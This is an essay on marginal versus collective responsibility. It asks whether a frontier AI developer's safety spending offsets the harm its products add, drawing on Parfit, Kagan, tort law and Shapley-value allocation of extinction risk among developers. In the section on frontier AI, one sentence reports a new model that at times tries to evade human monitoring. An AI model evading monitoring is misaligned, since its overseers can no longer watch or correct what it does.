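# Marginal and collective responsibility: can a firm's safety spending cancel the harm its products add?

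## The question, and the terms it turns on

When several people or firms cause a harm together, there are two broad ways to judge each one's part. Marginal accounting holds each agent responsible for the difference between what happened and what would have happened had that agent not taken part. Collective accounting starts from the harm they all produced together and then determines what each agent is responsible for. The two methods agree when one agent causes all the harm, but they may disagree when several factories pollute the same river, since each owner can truthfully say that the water would be foul even without his factory. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are in a similar position, except that some of them also pay for protection against the dangers of their own technology.

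In a simple example that captures most of the problem, a firm's products add 10 units of expected harm over a year (the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability), and its safety spending prevents 12 units. Because the world is 2 units better off on balance, the firm claims to owe nothing.

### Making the debit small, and cancelling it

A firm in this position has two quite different defences, and in debate they tend to blur into one.

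The firm can argue that it added less harm than its products caused. Say its products caused 10 units of harm. Had it stayed out of the market, its rivals would have sold much the same product to much the same customers and caused 9 units, so the firm added only 1. This is the replacement argument: an agent does little or no wrong by acting, because someone else would have done the same or worse. The argument requires no safety spending, but it works only if the rivals could have built the product about as soon and theirs would have been about as dangerous.

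Or the firm can leave the debit at 10 and set a credit against it. The rivals then no longer matter. The argument depends on whether the spending prevents 12 units of harm, and on whether harm prevented for some people can make up for harm done to others. The second premise is a moral one that the replacement argument doesn't need.

So refuting one defence does not refute the other. If the rivals turn out to be years behind, the debit returns to 10, but the credit is still 12. If the safety spending turns out to prevent only 3 units, a firm with capable rivals can still say that it added just 1. If a firm uses both defences and the figure of 10 already excludes the harm that rivals would have caused, it cannot subtract that harm again. And if it considers what would have happened anyway when calculating the debit, it must do the same for the credit. If other funders would have prevented 11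 of those 12 units, then the firm added 1 and prevented 1, so it has no surplus.

The replacement argument has some merit. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a philosophy blog post, describes a person surrounded by others who are determined to cause a harmful outcome and certain to succeed whatever he does. Abstaining would achieve nothing, and the post argues that the fault lies with the bad actors, not with the moral theory that excuses him. That seems right, but it depends heavily on the others being certain to succeed. The post distinguishes this from a harder case, in which everyone in a group successfully follows the same moral theory and the group still causes the harm.

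Competing firms may be closer to that harder case. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), a paper on how developers should decide what level of risk is too much, considers what would happen if companies counted their competitors' expected systems in their own estimates. Each might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. In that situation, no firm's rivals are certain to act regardless of what it does, because they are also basing their decisions on what they expect others to do.

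The blog post *Marginal risk is BS* attacks this style of reasoning in AI policy, and the discussion under it shows how easily the two defences are confused. The post imagines a laboratory that does gain-of-function research, the kind that may make a pathogen more dangerous, with security so poor that it has a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic. The laboratory then learns that another one is just as careless, which is obviously no excuse. But the example is a weaker objection to marginal accounting than it seems, because the two laboratories together create a monthly risk of almost 2%. Each still adds nearly its full 1%, so both are at fault under marginal accounting. The replacement argument applies only where one agent's harm would take the place of another's.

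A commenter objected that the post had missed what AI developers actually believe, which is that their own contribution improves the odds of a good future. The post's author replied that it was criticizing the institutional use of "marginal risk", not anyone's private reasons for working in the field. Both have a point. A firm that adds almost nothing to a danger has not improved anything. To be beneficial, it must also do some good of its own or take the place of rivals who would have been worse.

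### The vocabulary

A *collective harm* is a harm or risk that several agents produce together, where no one of them may be necessary for it. Hundreds of people cut across a lawn and the grass dies, as it would have done if any one of them had walked round. (Philosophers call a harm overdetermined when it has more causes than it needed.)

An agent's *counterfactual contribution*, or marginal contribution, is the harm that occurs minus the harm that would have occurred if the agent had not acted, taking into account how others would have responded. If a boy eats the last slice of cake while his sister is reaching for it, his counterfactual contribution to the empty plate is zero, because she would have eaten the slice if he hadn't.

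*Absolute risk* is the total risk that a model or an industry poses. *Marginal risk* is the risk that a model adds to a stated baseline. For a driver on an icy road, the absolute risk is the whole chance of a crash, and the marginal risk of worn tyres is the extra chance of a crash compared with driving on good ones.

There are decent reasons to use marginal risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that the absolute risk of a catastrophe is very hard to estimate because catastrophes are rare and the evidence is thin. They add that a comparison can still be meaningful when both probabilities are uncertain. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* generally prefers marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, rather than for those it creates. It also recommends stating the increase as an absolute number, not a percentage,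 because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

The difficulty is choosing a baseline, and Williams and colleagues list several that a developer could use: what a human can do without the model, the models available in some earlier year, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. The same system could look alarming against the human baseline and harmless against the competitor's. They also note that using a competitor's model as the baseline is odd by the standards of other industries. An aviation company would probably not persuade its regulator to accept weaker safety measures by arguing that a competitor has killed more people.

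An *offset* is an act meant to prevent or remove at least as much harm as another act of the same agent adds. *Can we offset immorality?*, a blog post, gives the example of someone who takes a housemate's yoghurt from the fridge and replaces it with an identical one before the housemate gets home. The post also describes looser cases. In one, a person breaks a promise to come to a friend's game and makes up for it with a dinner, so the friend suffers the harm but gets something in return. In another, a person eats a steak that causes 10 units of expected harm to future cattle and gives $50 to an animal charity, which produces 50 units of benefit for other animals. The firm's case is much more like the steak than the yoghurt, because the people its safety spending protects need not be the people its products hurt. In all of these cases, the good deed must be something the agent would not otherwise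 have done, a condition called additionality.

### Four senses of "responsible"

The firm's conclusion that it owes nothing is less definite than it sounds, because "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated four of them with a story about a sea captain, which Johnson retells in the encyclopedia article *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his job. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. The doctors thought him sane and so responsible for his actions, and a court held him legally responsible for the deaths. Hart called these role, causal, capacity and liability responsibility. Johnson adds blameworthiness, which typically presupposes a sound mind, a breach of duty and a causal link to the harm.

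Weighing a firm's safety spending against the harm its products add involves four separate questions: whether the firm caused the harm, whether it deserves blame, whether it must pay, and whether it has a duty to do something now. *Vincent v. Lake Erie* (Supreme Court of Minnesota, 1910) is a much better guide to how the answers can differ than Hart's captain, who did badly on every count.

On 27 November 1905 the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm began. By ten in the evening the wind had reached fifty miles an hour and no tug could come to tow the ship away. The crew kept it tied to the dock, replacing any line that broke or chafed, sometimes with a larger one. The waves kept lifting the hull and throwing it against the dock. The dock's owners sued for $1,200, and a jury awarded them $500.

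The court held that the crew had clearly caused the damage, because they deliberately kept the ship tied to the dock. It also found that they had shown good judgement and prudent seamanship, and that casting off would have been highly imprudent. The shipowner still had to pay, though the crew were not at fault, because they had saved the ship by letting it damage the dock. But causing damage does not always make an owner liable. The court said the owner would have owed nothing if the lines had parted without negligence and the ship had drifted into another boat.

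The judgment also discusses a duty that does not depend on prior fault. It describes a Vermont case, *Ploof v. Putnam*, in which a vessel tied up at a private dock without permission during a storm, and the dock owner's representative cast it off. The Vermont court held the dock owner liable for the resulting injuries. Although he had not caused the storm or invited the vessel, he had a duty to let it stay while the danger lasted.

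Two of the Minnesota judges dissented because they thought that if the master had taken due care, the damage was an inevitable accident and the dock's owners should bear it. In effect they wanted to tie payment to fault. Many people share that instinct, but it is not the general rule. Steel, in *Culpability and Compensation*, calls it almost undeniable that English private law can hold people liable to compensate others even if they are not morally culpable. It is even easier to find cases where someone causes harm without being to blame. *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, a philosophical paper, describes a person who flicks a light switch that somebody has secretly rigged to a bomb.

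The replacement argument mainly concerns causation, since its conclusion is that the firm made little difference. Even if that is entirely right, it doesn't show that the firm is free of blame, just as the crew's blamelessness didn't show that the shipowner need not pay. The offset argument has a different gap. The shipowner owed $500 to the people whose dock his ship had damaged, and he would presumably still have owed it if he had spent $600 on lighthouses that year. Likewise, even if a firm's safety spending prevents more harm than its products add, that doesn't settle who owes compensation to the people the products harm.

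The question of what duty an agent has now is the easiest to overlook, and it may matter most for an industry. Most philosophers who write about collective responsibility look backward and ask whether a group caused a harm in a way that makes the group blameworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) recounts that critics have long doubted whether a group can have the intentions or make the choices that blame requires, and that one of them, H. D. Lewis, called the whole idea barbarous. Forward-looking responsibility concerns what an agent can be expected to do to remedy a harm and prevent it from happening again. This notion leaves open whether that task falls to those who caused the harm or to those best able to prevent it. Competing developers have no common will, so it is hard to say whether "the industry" can be guilty, but we can ask what its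 members should do next without settling that.

### Why frontier AI raises the question

The harms at issue reach far beyond the companies' customers. An AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, could cut off the water supply to a household that has never used a model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. They sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society at large, such as changes in the labour market.

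The firms whose products may add harm also spend money to prevent it. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI unveiled Astra, which it described as its most capable model so far and one that can at times try to evade human monitoring. That day it also pledged US$1 billion in subsidised access to its cybersecurity tools, training and technical support for organisations that protect critical services, according to a Reuters story that The Straits Times ran as *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*. OpenAI expected AI-enabled attacks to become far more widespread within months. The OpenAI Foundation, which shares the company's name and mission, counts "AI Resilience" among its three initial priority programmes. The US$1 billion measures the support OpenAI pledged. Weighing that support against any harm its products add would require an estimate of the harm the support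 prevents, which none of this yet provides.

The replacement argument already appears in company policy. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with a published safety framework referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The structure of the industry makes the argument tempting, since each frontier developer is one of several. *Marginal risk is BS* counts between three and ten of them and argues that each one's marginal risk should therefore be roughly a third to a tenth of the total, a reduction that would hardly make an unacceptable risk of human extinction acceptable.

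A commenter showed that the fraction can be far smaller. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligence that could kill everyone, and each has only a 10% chance of having made it safe by then. The first to build one determines the outcome for everyone. The chance of catastrophe is then 89.28%, compared with 86.4% for two developers, so the third adds less than 3 percentage points.

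The post's author conceded that the original estimate was too naive, though more accurate where the risks are small, and added that developers' risks are correlated because they use similar technology. That can shrink the marginal figure further, since a flaw shared by all the systems would remain if one company left. The commenter's numbers are invented and the model is crude, but it shows that marginal accounting can leave most of a risk unattributed to any developer. Each of the three developers can correctly say that its presence adds 2.88 points, yet those contributions total less than 9 points out of almost 90.

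## Counterfactual contribution: does it matter what would have happened anyway?

A developer that claims to add only 2.88 points to a risk of almost 90 is relying on the following principle, which many philosophers take seriously.

1. If an act is wrong because of its effects on other people, it is wrong because those effects are bad for them.
2. The effects of an act are whatever would have been different without it.
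3. So if nothing would have been different without it, the act is not wrong because of its effects.

The conclusion leaves other objections open, since an act that changes nothing may still break a promise. The argument also relies on an unstated premise, that only the effects of the single act matter, and not the combined effects of what several people do. Anyone who wants to condemn an agent on the basis of effects has to reject one of these premises or show that the agent did make a difference.

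### Harms too small to notice

Sometimes an agent does make a difference but spreads it so thinly that nobody notices. The philosopher Jonathan Glover gave the best-known example in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". A hundred bandits arrive in a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch, each with a plate of 100 baked beans. If each bandit took one plate, he would leave one villager hungry. Instead, each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers are left with no lunch, but each bandit can say that no villager would have missed the one bean he took.

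Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course, explains Glover's principle of divisibility. Under this principle, when a harm builds up from contributions too small to notice, we should count each one as a fraction of the harm, not as zero. Each bandit stole 100 beans, which is one lunch. Glover did not extend the principle to elections, where votes beyond a sharp boundary change nothing. He accepted that an act that makes no difference at all isn't wrong.

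The band-of-thieves case is therefore not a counterexample to the counterfactual principle, because if one bandit had stayed at home, the villagers would have had 100 more beans between them. Real disasters can have a similar structure. Shrader-Frechette (1987) points out that the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal toxic leak, besides killing and sickening people, allegedly did slight and imperceptible harm to many others.

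Pain is a harder case because, while a bean exists whether or not anyone misses it, it is not obvious that a pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing. Parfit (1984) built a case around this doubt in *Reasons and Persons*. At first, a thousand torturers each turn a switch on their own victim's machine a thousand times a day. No single turn makes a perceptible difference, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. The torturers then reorganise so that each presses one button, which turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

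Parfit thought that each torturer acts just as wrongly as he used to. One explanation is that pain can get imperceptibly worse, so each torturer inflicts a tiny amount of extra suffering on each of a thousand people, which together equal what he used to inflict on one. If instead no single turn makes the pain worse, then the pain after one turn is no worse than after none, the pain after two is no worse than after one, and so on up to a thousand, so a victim in agony would be no worse off than when he started. To avoid that strange result, we would have to stop assuming that "no worse than" carries along a chain of comparisons.

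Parfit preferred not to rest his case on imperceptible pain, because of a variant in which only one torturer turns up. Each victim is already in about as much pain, from natural causes, as 500 turns of the switch would produce. The torturer presses his button and makes each victim's pain imperceptibly worse. Parfit was inclined to think that he acts wrongly, but knew many people who disagreed. Anyone who thinks the lone torturer does nothing wrong can't condemn the thousand torturers just by adding up each one's tiny effects, since his effects are the same as theirs. Parfit therefore thought it safer to appeal to what the torturers do together. Shrader-Frechette agrees with him that we shouldn't ignore imperceptible harms to large numbers of people, but she finds his three main arguments highly questionable.

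### Why not just divide the total?

The harm that Glover attributes to each bandit happens to match an equal share of the total, 10,000 beans divided by 100, but Parfit considered it a plain mistake to divide harm this way as a general rule. Under this rule, which he called the share-of-the-total view, each of three developers would answer for a third of the risk.

Rising water has trapped a hundred miners in a shaft. A lift will bring them up if four people stand on a platform to provide the weight. Five people are available, and one of them could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people on her own. If she joins the rescue, five people save a hundred, so her share is 20 lives. Since 20 is more than 10, on the share view she should join. But the other four would have saved the miners without her, so if she joins, ten people die whom she could have saved.

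One could revise the view by subtracting from her share whatever her arrival takes from the others' shares. The other four would save 25 lives each without her and 20 each with her. She therefore reduces their shares by 20 in total, which cancels her own 20, so the revised view correctly implies that she should go and save the ten.

Suppose that only four people are available, and that one of them could save fifty people elsewhere. Her share of the miners is 25, so even the patched view implies that she should save the fifty, leaving all hundred miners to die. The view needs another patch, which credits her with anything she adds to the others' shares. Without her the other three save nobody, so she adds 75 to their shares, and with her own 25 that makes 100. This gives the right answers, but it abandons the idea of a share, because each of the four now counts as having saved all hundred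 miners. Parfit concluded that we should ask which act would leave people best off overall, which is how the counterfactual principle measures an act's effects.

Counted this way, the contributions no longer add up to the total. Four rescuers each get credit for a hundred lives when there were only a hundred lives to save. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, a blog post, describes a debate won by two judges' votes to one. The win depended on the debater and on both of those judges, so each of the three is responsible for the whole victory. With the three developers, the contributions instead fall far short of the total. This needn't matter to someone deciding whether to go to the mine, but it does matter for splitting a bill. People who need to do that use methods such as the Shapley value, whose portions do add up.

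### Two bullets

Overdetermined harms are a stronger objection to the principle that only the effects of single acts matter. X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. He would still have died if only one of them had fired, so neither act, taken alone, made him worse off. The principle then implies that neither acted wrongly, which Parfit called absurd.

He kept the counterfactual definition of harm, so he accepted that neither X nor Y harmed the victim. But he gave up the unstated premise that an act must harm someone to be wrong. He argued that an act that harms nobody can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. X and Y together killed the man, since he would have lived if neither had fired.

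Rejecting the share view is consistent with condemning people for what a group did. The share view fails because it measures one person's act by dividing up the effect of everyone's acts, and the result may not match any difference she can make. Parfit's claim about sets involves no such division, so it doesn't make X guilty of half a killing. X and Y each acted wrongly because of what they did together.

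The group must be limited somehow, because the man would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, and Astaire is innocent. Parfit defines the group as the smallest one such that nobody would have suffered the harm if all its members had acted differently. This excludes Astaire. It also means that extra killers don't reduce anyone's part in the harm. If Z fires a third fatal bullet, the man survives only if all three hold their fire, so all three belong to the group.

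Whether someone belongs to the group that together causes a harm can depend on why they acted. Suppose X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, and Y kills him painlessly before it takes effect. If Y would have killed him regardless, neither could have saved him by abstaining alone, and Parfit holds that they harmed him together. But suppose Y kills him as a side effect of saving someone else's life, and does so only because the man is already dying. Y would have left him alone if X hadn't poisoned him, so the group consists only of X, even though Y did the killing. Likewise, if a rival entered the market only because the leading company did, the leader can't claim that the rival's product would have existed anyway.

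The test has gaps. Suppose all five rescuers stand on the platform. The lift would have failed if any two had stayed away, and there are ten such pairs, so there is no one smallest group, as Parfit admitted. A killer with a backup is a harder case. If X shoots while Y waits nearby, ready to shoot if X loses his nerve, X's shot makes no difference to whether the man dies. But because it is the only shot, it is unclear what set of harmful acts it belongs to. A firm whose rivals would take over its customers is often closer to X's position than to that of two people firing at once.

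Parfit had another reason for looking beyond single acts. Two people might each face a choice between two options, where the outcome is best if both choose the second, second-best if both choose the first, and bad if they choose differently. If both have chosen the first, each is doing the best he can given the other's choice. Parfit thought each should also ask whether they could do better together, and that if one of them could persuade the other to switch, he ought to do so.

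### The reply from expected effects

Much of this may be unnecessary. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that people who judge acts only by their results can keep every premise of the counterfactual principle, including the unstated one. He thinks that someone who says "it makes no difference" is usually justified in saying only that it probably makes no difference.

Kagan's main example is buying a chicken. He assumes that a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than the customer enjoys eating it. Suppose a butcher orders one crate of 100 chickens for every 100 he sells, and let one chicken's suffering be one unit of harm. (Kagan uses crates of 25.) If the butcher sells 730 chickens in a day, he orders seven crates, and he would have done the same at 729. But if he sells exactly 700, any one of the 700 customers could have cut the order to six crates by not buying. A customer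 who has no idea what the total will be has a 1 in 100 chance of causing 100 more chickens to suffer. That is 1 unit of expected harm, the same as if the butcher ordered a new chicken after every sale. If the meal is worth 0.4 units to the customer, he should expect to do 0.6 units of net harm. The size of the crate doesn't change this result, because a crate twice as big halves the chance and doubles the harm.

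In general, if *n* similar acts together produce a harm of size *B* and a benefit of size *g*, and each is equally likely to be the one that matters, the expected net effect of each act is (*g* − *B*)/*n*. This is negative whenever the harm exceeds the benefit. The harm term, *B*/*n*, looks like a share of the total, but Kagan explicitly refuses to assign shares, because being part of a group that does harm doesn't show that one's own act had any results. His figure is an average over what the act might do, and it changes when the agent learns more.

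Parfit had already warned against ignoring tiny chances. He cited an estimate that a vote in one of the large marginal states had a one in 100 million chance of deciding a US presidential election. There were then 200 million Americans, so the expected benefit of the vote was twice what the average American would gain if the better candidate won. Voting was worthwhile if that gain was more than half the burden of voting. He argued that nuclear engineers should not ignore tiny chances either, because if each component of a reactor has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, and there are many reactors with many such components, a catastrophe will happen fairly soon.

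A single act can have expected effects even without a clear threshold, such as the number of votes needed to win an election. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong denies that a Sunday drive harms anyone by contributing to climate change. In *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms*, Elson (2024) recounts John Broome's reply that the atmosphere is chaotic, so the emissions from one trip may cause a tornado that would not otherwise have happened. They may also prevent one, but storms become more frequent as greenhouse gases build up, so an extra tornado is slightly more likely than a prevented one. Elson adds that an objection to the drive would still need a plausible principle that forbids very small expected harms.

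Kagan admits that the argument depends on ignorance. He imagines a customer who has proof that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken that day and that the butcher orders at multiples of 25, so his purchase will bring the total to 67 and change nothing. Kagan has no objection to that purchase, leaving aside any influence on other people. If X thinks there is a 10% chance that Y will miss, his own shot adds a tenth of an expected death, which is more than enough to condemn it. If X is certain that Y will fire and hit, he is in the same position as the customer. His shot adds nothing, and any objection to it needs another basis. Katz, for instance, argues that a purchase can contribute causally to a massively overdetermined harm without making a difference to it, and that this can make the buyer complicit.

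A frontier developer knows more about its rivals than a shopper knows about other shoppers, but it doesn't know which models those rivals will finish next year or how dangerous they will be. So when it says that something would have happened anyway, it is stating a probability, and even a modest chance of being wrong matters if the harm is large enough.

### Two objections to Kagan

Kagan's argument requires a trigger, and the case of the harmless torturers doesn't seem to have one. He replies that the case is impossible. The victim says he isn't in pain when no switches are on, and says he is when a thousand are on. If every step felt exactly like the one before, his answer would never change. So at least one step must feel different, and no torturer knows that it isn't the one he causes.

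Julia Nefsky, a leading critic of this solution, describes in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* everyday choices where serious harm would be avoided or reduced if enough people chose differently, although no single choice seems to make a difference. The difficulty for Kagan's proof is that a victim in a borderline state might switch from answering no to answering yes even though the feeling hasn't changed. Similarly, someone who watches a man lose his hair one strand at a time will eventually start calling him bald, but it doesn't follow that one particular hair made him so.

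This damages the proof more than the conclusion. If a single scale can measure how bad a pain is, the thousand steps must add up to the whole difference between comfort and agony, so the average step is a thousandth of that difference. A torturer who has no idea which step is his should expect to add about that much, whether or not anyone could notice it. Anyone who rejects this must deny that such a scale exists, which is possible but probably means giving up the chain of comparisons that Parfit relied on.

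The other objection, associated with Mark Budolfson, is about how markets work, and it causes more trouble in practice. Kagan assumes that if a crate holds n chickens, a customer has about a 1 in n chance of changing the order. Suppose instead that the butcher always sells between 710 and 760 chickens a week, orders eight crates every week and throws away what is left. He still orders roughly one chicken for each one he sells, but a single purchase has almost no chance of changing his order. There may be several more layers of stock and waste between the shop and the farm. A customer therefore can't work out the expected effect of his purchase from the average number of chickens ordered per chicken sold, or from the size of a crate.

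A good reply is that slack in the supply chain can absorb one purchase but not an unlimited number of them. Suppose that if people bought 100,000 fewer chickens, farms would raise 70,000 fewer. Each purchase then has an average effect of 0.7 chickens, and a customer with no reason to think his own is unusual should expect about the same. This is less tidy than Kagan's version, because the figure is no longer exactly 1 and someone has to study the market to find it.

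So the expected-effects reply still works as a rule for people who don't know whether their own act will make the difference. They should assume that it does about as much harm as the average act of its kind, and estimating that average takes evidence. A frontier developer's decision to release a model is more like 100,000 purchases than one, so ordinary slack is unlikely to absorb it. A much more serious doubt is whether rivals would fill the gap if the developer held the model back, which depends on the particular companies and dates.

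### Choosing between options

It is hard to find a better guide to what to do next than the counterfactual principle, despite its trouble with overdetermined harms. Parfit imagines someone who could easily save either J's life or K's arm. If she doesn't save J, somebody else certainly will, but nobody else can save K's arm. In the ordinary sense of "benefit", she would benefit J far more by saving his life than K by saving his arm. But J will live whichever she chooses, and K will keep his arm only if she saves it.

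Even the claim about sets of acts needs this kind of check. In another of Parfit's cases, a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart that will carry it to wounded men in the desert. A latecomer arrives with one more pint when the cart is already full. If she adds it, a pint of water will just go down a drain, even though she will have joined a group of people who together help the wounded. Parfit had to add a rule that nobody has a moral reason to join a group that is already too large, or would be if they joined. A group is too large if it could lose a member without doing any less good.

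A company may have to choose between funding a large safety project and a small one. If another donor is certain to pay for the large project and nobody else will pay for the small one, funding the large project leaves the small one undone.

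## Dividing a shared harm into portions

A regulator who wants three AI developers to pay into a compensation fund needs portions that add up to the whole harm. If the developers were like those in the blog commenter's example, charging each for its counterfactual contribution to the harm would leave most of the fund empty.

In that example, each of the three developers has an 80% chance of building a superintelligence, all three are equally likely to build one first, and the first one built has a 90% chance of killing everyone. With one developer, the risk is 80% of 90%, or 72%. With two, the chance that both fail is 4%, so the risk is 96% of 90%, or 86.4%. With three, the chance that all fail is 0.8%, so the risk is 99.2% of 90%, or 89.28%.

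### Three ways to divide 89.28 points

Last-in accounting treats each developer as if it had joined after the other two, so each is responsible for 2.88 percentage points of risk. Together they are responsible for 8.64 points, which leaves the other 80.64 points assigned to nobody. The largest increase in risk, from 0 to 72%, occurs when the first developer starts work, but last-in accounting never treats any developer as the first.

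The obvious alternative is equal shares of 29.76 points each. A variant divides the harm in proportion to output, such as sales or computing power, much as some courts have used market shares. Both rules account for the whole harm, but neither depends on how each developer's presence changes it. Parfit objected to dividing totals for this reason. A developer with a perfectly safe product would still be assigned a third of the harm under equal shares, and more than a third under the output rule if the product sold well.

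The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a compromise between the two approaches. Each developer's share is the amount by which the risk rises when it enters the field, averaged over every order in which the developers could enter one at a time. Three developers can enter in six orders. Each developer comes first in two of them and adds 72 points, second in two and adds 14.4, and last in two and adds 2.88. Its share is therefore (72 + 14.4 + 2.88)/3, or 29.76 points.

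For *n* agents, the Shapley value of agent *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *S* runs over every group of agents that leaves out *i* (including the empty group), |*S*| is the number of agents in it, and *v*(*S*) is the harm that group would produce by itself. The second bracket is what *i* adds to the group. The first is the fraction of all orders in which exactly that group has entered before *i*. For three developers, the empty group has a weight of 1/3, each of the two one-member groups has 1/6, and the group of both rivals has 1/3. That gives 24 + 4.8 + 0.96, which is again 29.76.

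The portions always add up to the whole harm because the charges in each order do. In this example, 29.76% is also the chance that a given developer's own system kills everyone, since the chance of a catastrophe is 89.28% and each developer is equally likely to cause it. A developer could truthfully report a marginal risk of 2.88 percentage points while having a nearly 30% chance of causing the catastrophe.

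Equal shares and Shapley values are the same when the three developers are identical. They differ if the third developer is much weaker, with only a 20% chance of building such a system. The total risk is then 87.12%, and the rules divide it as follows if we use each developer's chance of success as its output.

| Rule | Each strong developer | Weak developer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-in contribution | 11.52 | 0.72 | 23.76 |
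| Equal share | 29.04 | 29.04 | 87.12 |
| Output-based share | 38.72 | 9.68 | 87.12 |
| Shapley value | 39.84 | 7.44 | 87.12 |

Equal shares are unfair to the weak developer. The output-based share is much closer to the Shapley value, but it is still a little too high for the weak developer because it doesn't account for how often one of the stronger developers would cause the harm anyway.

### When last-in accounting is good enough

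Now suppose that each of the three developers instead poses an independent 1% risk of some disaster. The total risk is 1 − 0.99³, or 2.9701%. Each last-in contribution is 0.9801 points, and each Shapley value is 0.9900. The last-in contributions leave only about 0.03 points unassigned, which is 1% of the total and too little to matter to a regulator. When risks are small and independent, two developers will hardly ever cause the same disaster, so there is almost no overlap to divide.

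Whether the developers' risks are independent matters as much as how large they are. If all three systems share a design flaw that has a 1% chance of causing the disaster, and nothing else can cause it, the total risk is 1% and removing one developer changes nothing. Each last-in contribution is therefore zero, while each Shapley value is a third of a point. In a more realistic case, half of each developer's 1% comes from a shared flaw and half from its own mistakes. The total risk is then about 1.99%. Each developer's last-in contribution is about 0.50 points and its Shapley value about 0.66, so last-in accounting leaves roughly a quarter of the risk unassigned. A developer therefore can't justify last-in accounting just by showing that its risk is small.

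Last-in contributions can also add up to more than the total risk. Suppose that a developer working alone would pose a 1% risk, but two developers racing each other cut corners and each pose an independent 2% risk. The combined risk is 3.96%. If either developer left, the risk would fall to 1%, so each has a last-in contribution of 2.96 percentage points, and the two contributions add up to 5.92. The Shapley value assigns each developer 1.98 points, which add up to the combined risk.

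Climate scientists face the same problem when they estimate how much a country has contributed to global warming. They usually run a climate model with and without the country's emissions. This works well for carbon dioxide, because the warming it causes is roughly proportional to cumulative emissions. But an extra tonne of methane causes less warming when there is already more methane in the air, so removing one country at a time understates each country's contribution. *Methane and the Warming Blame Game* (Wheatley, 2025) compared this method with Shapley values for warming since 1850. Removing one country or group at a time left about 3% of the warming unallocated and understated the part due to methane by about 20%. The paper equates the unallocated warming to about 50 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, far more than most countries have ever emitted.

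Shapley values are also hard to calculate exactly when there are many parties, because the calculation requires the harm that every possible group would cause. Three developers require only eight harm estimates, but 200 countries would require 2²⁰⁰ runs of the model, so Wheatley had to combine most countries into negotiating groups.

For climate change, the choice of rule may matter less than the quality of the estimates. Trudinger and Enting compared seven methods of attribution in *Comparison of formalisms for attributing responsibility for climate change* and found that the results typically differed by a few per cent at most. Other choices, such as which climate model to use, produced about five times as much variation. This finding doesn't carry over to the three developers, because changing the rule changes each one's portion tenfold.

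### Dividing blame

The Shapley value is appealing partly because anyone who accepts a few modest conditions has to use it. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) applies three such conditions to blame. The portions must add up to the group's whole blame. Renaming the agents must not change the portions. And if an agent contributes at least as much to every possible group in one situation as in another, its portion must be at least as large in the first situation. The economist H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets all three conditions. Last-in contributions fail the first condition, and equal shares fail the third, since a developer's portion would grow when a rival became more dangerous, even if the developer's own contribution to every group stayed the same.

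Friedenberg and Halpern start from a case that last-in accounting handles badly. A hundred fishermen live by a lake, and the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so he does too, and the fish die out. Judged individually, each fisherman has a degree of blame close to zero, because he was right that he could hardly affect the outcome.

Their solution is to work out the blame of the whole group first and then divide it using the Shapley value. A group's blame depends on how much it could have reduced the chance of the bad outcome, and at what cost. There is little blame to divide if the fishermen had no common language and couldn't have coordinated, but a lot if they could easily have agreed on a fine for overfishing. So on this account, whether frontier developers could have agreed on limits affects how much blame there is to divide,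 as well as what the remedies might be.

The cost of acting differently also affects an individual's portion. In another of their examples, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill that everyone thinks should pass, but five members vote no. Given the beliefs of one of those five, the group's degree of blame is 0.390. Her own is 0.073 if switching her vote would have cost her 2,000 units, perhaps by angering constituents, and 0.120 if it would have cost her 500.

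Not everyone accepts that a group's blame must divide fully among its members. Friedenberg and Halpern mention the philosopher David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to a stew. The flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so nobody can assign each one a fixed share of it. Similarly, a group may be to blame in a way that doesn't break down into its members' blame. This seems true of some groups, such as a committee with a poisonous culture. The objection is less of a problem for someone dividing a bill, who has to divide it somehow. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) raises the separate worry that the agents who contribute most to a shared task may end up with the most blame.

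### The argument among donors

The liveliest debate about Shapley values has been among effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Many of them measure a donation by its counterfactual impact, but Sempere (2019) argued in *Shapley values* that they should use Shapley values instead.

The main complaint about counterfactual impact is that it double counts. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that produces 15 units of good, or each fund a separate $1,000 project that produces 10. The joint project needs both donations, so each donor can claim a counterfactual impact of 15, compared with 10 for a separate project. If both want to maximise their own counterfactual impact, they will choose the joint project and produce 15 units of good instead of 20. The Shapley value splits the joint project's 15 units equally,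 giving each donor 7.5. That is less than 10, so donors who maximise their Shapley value will correctly choose the separate projects.

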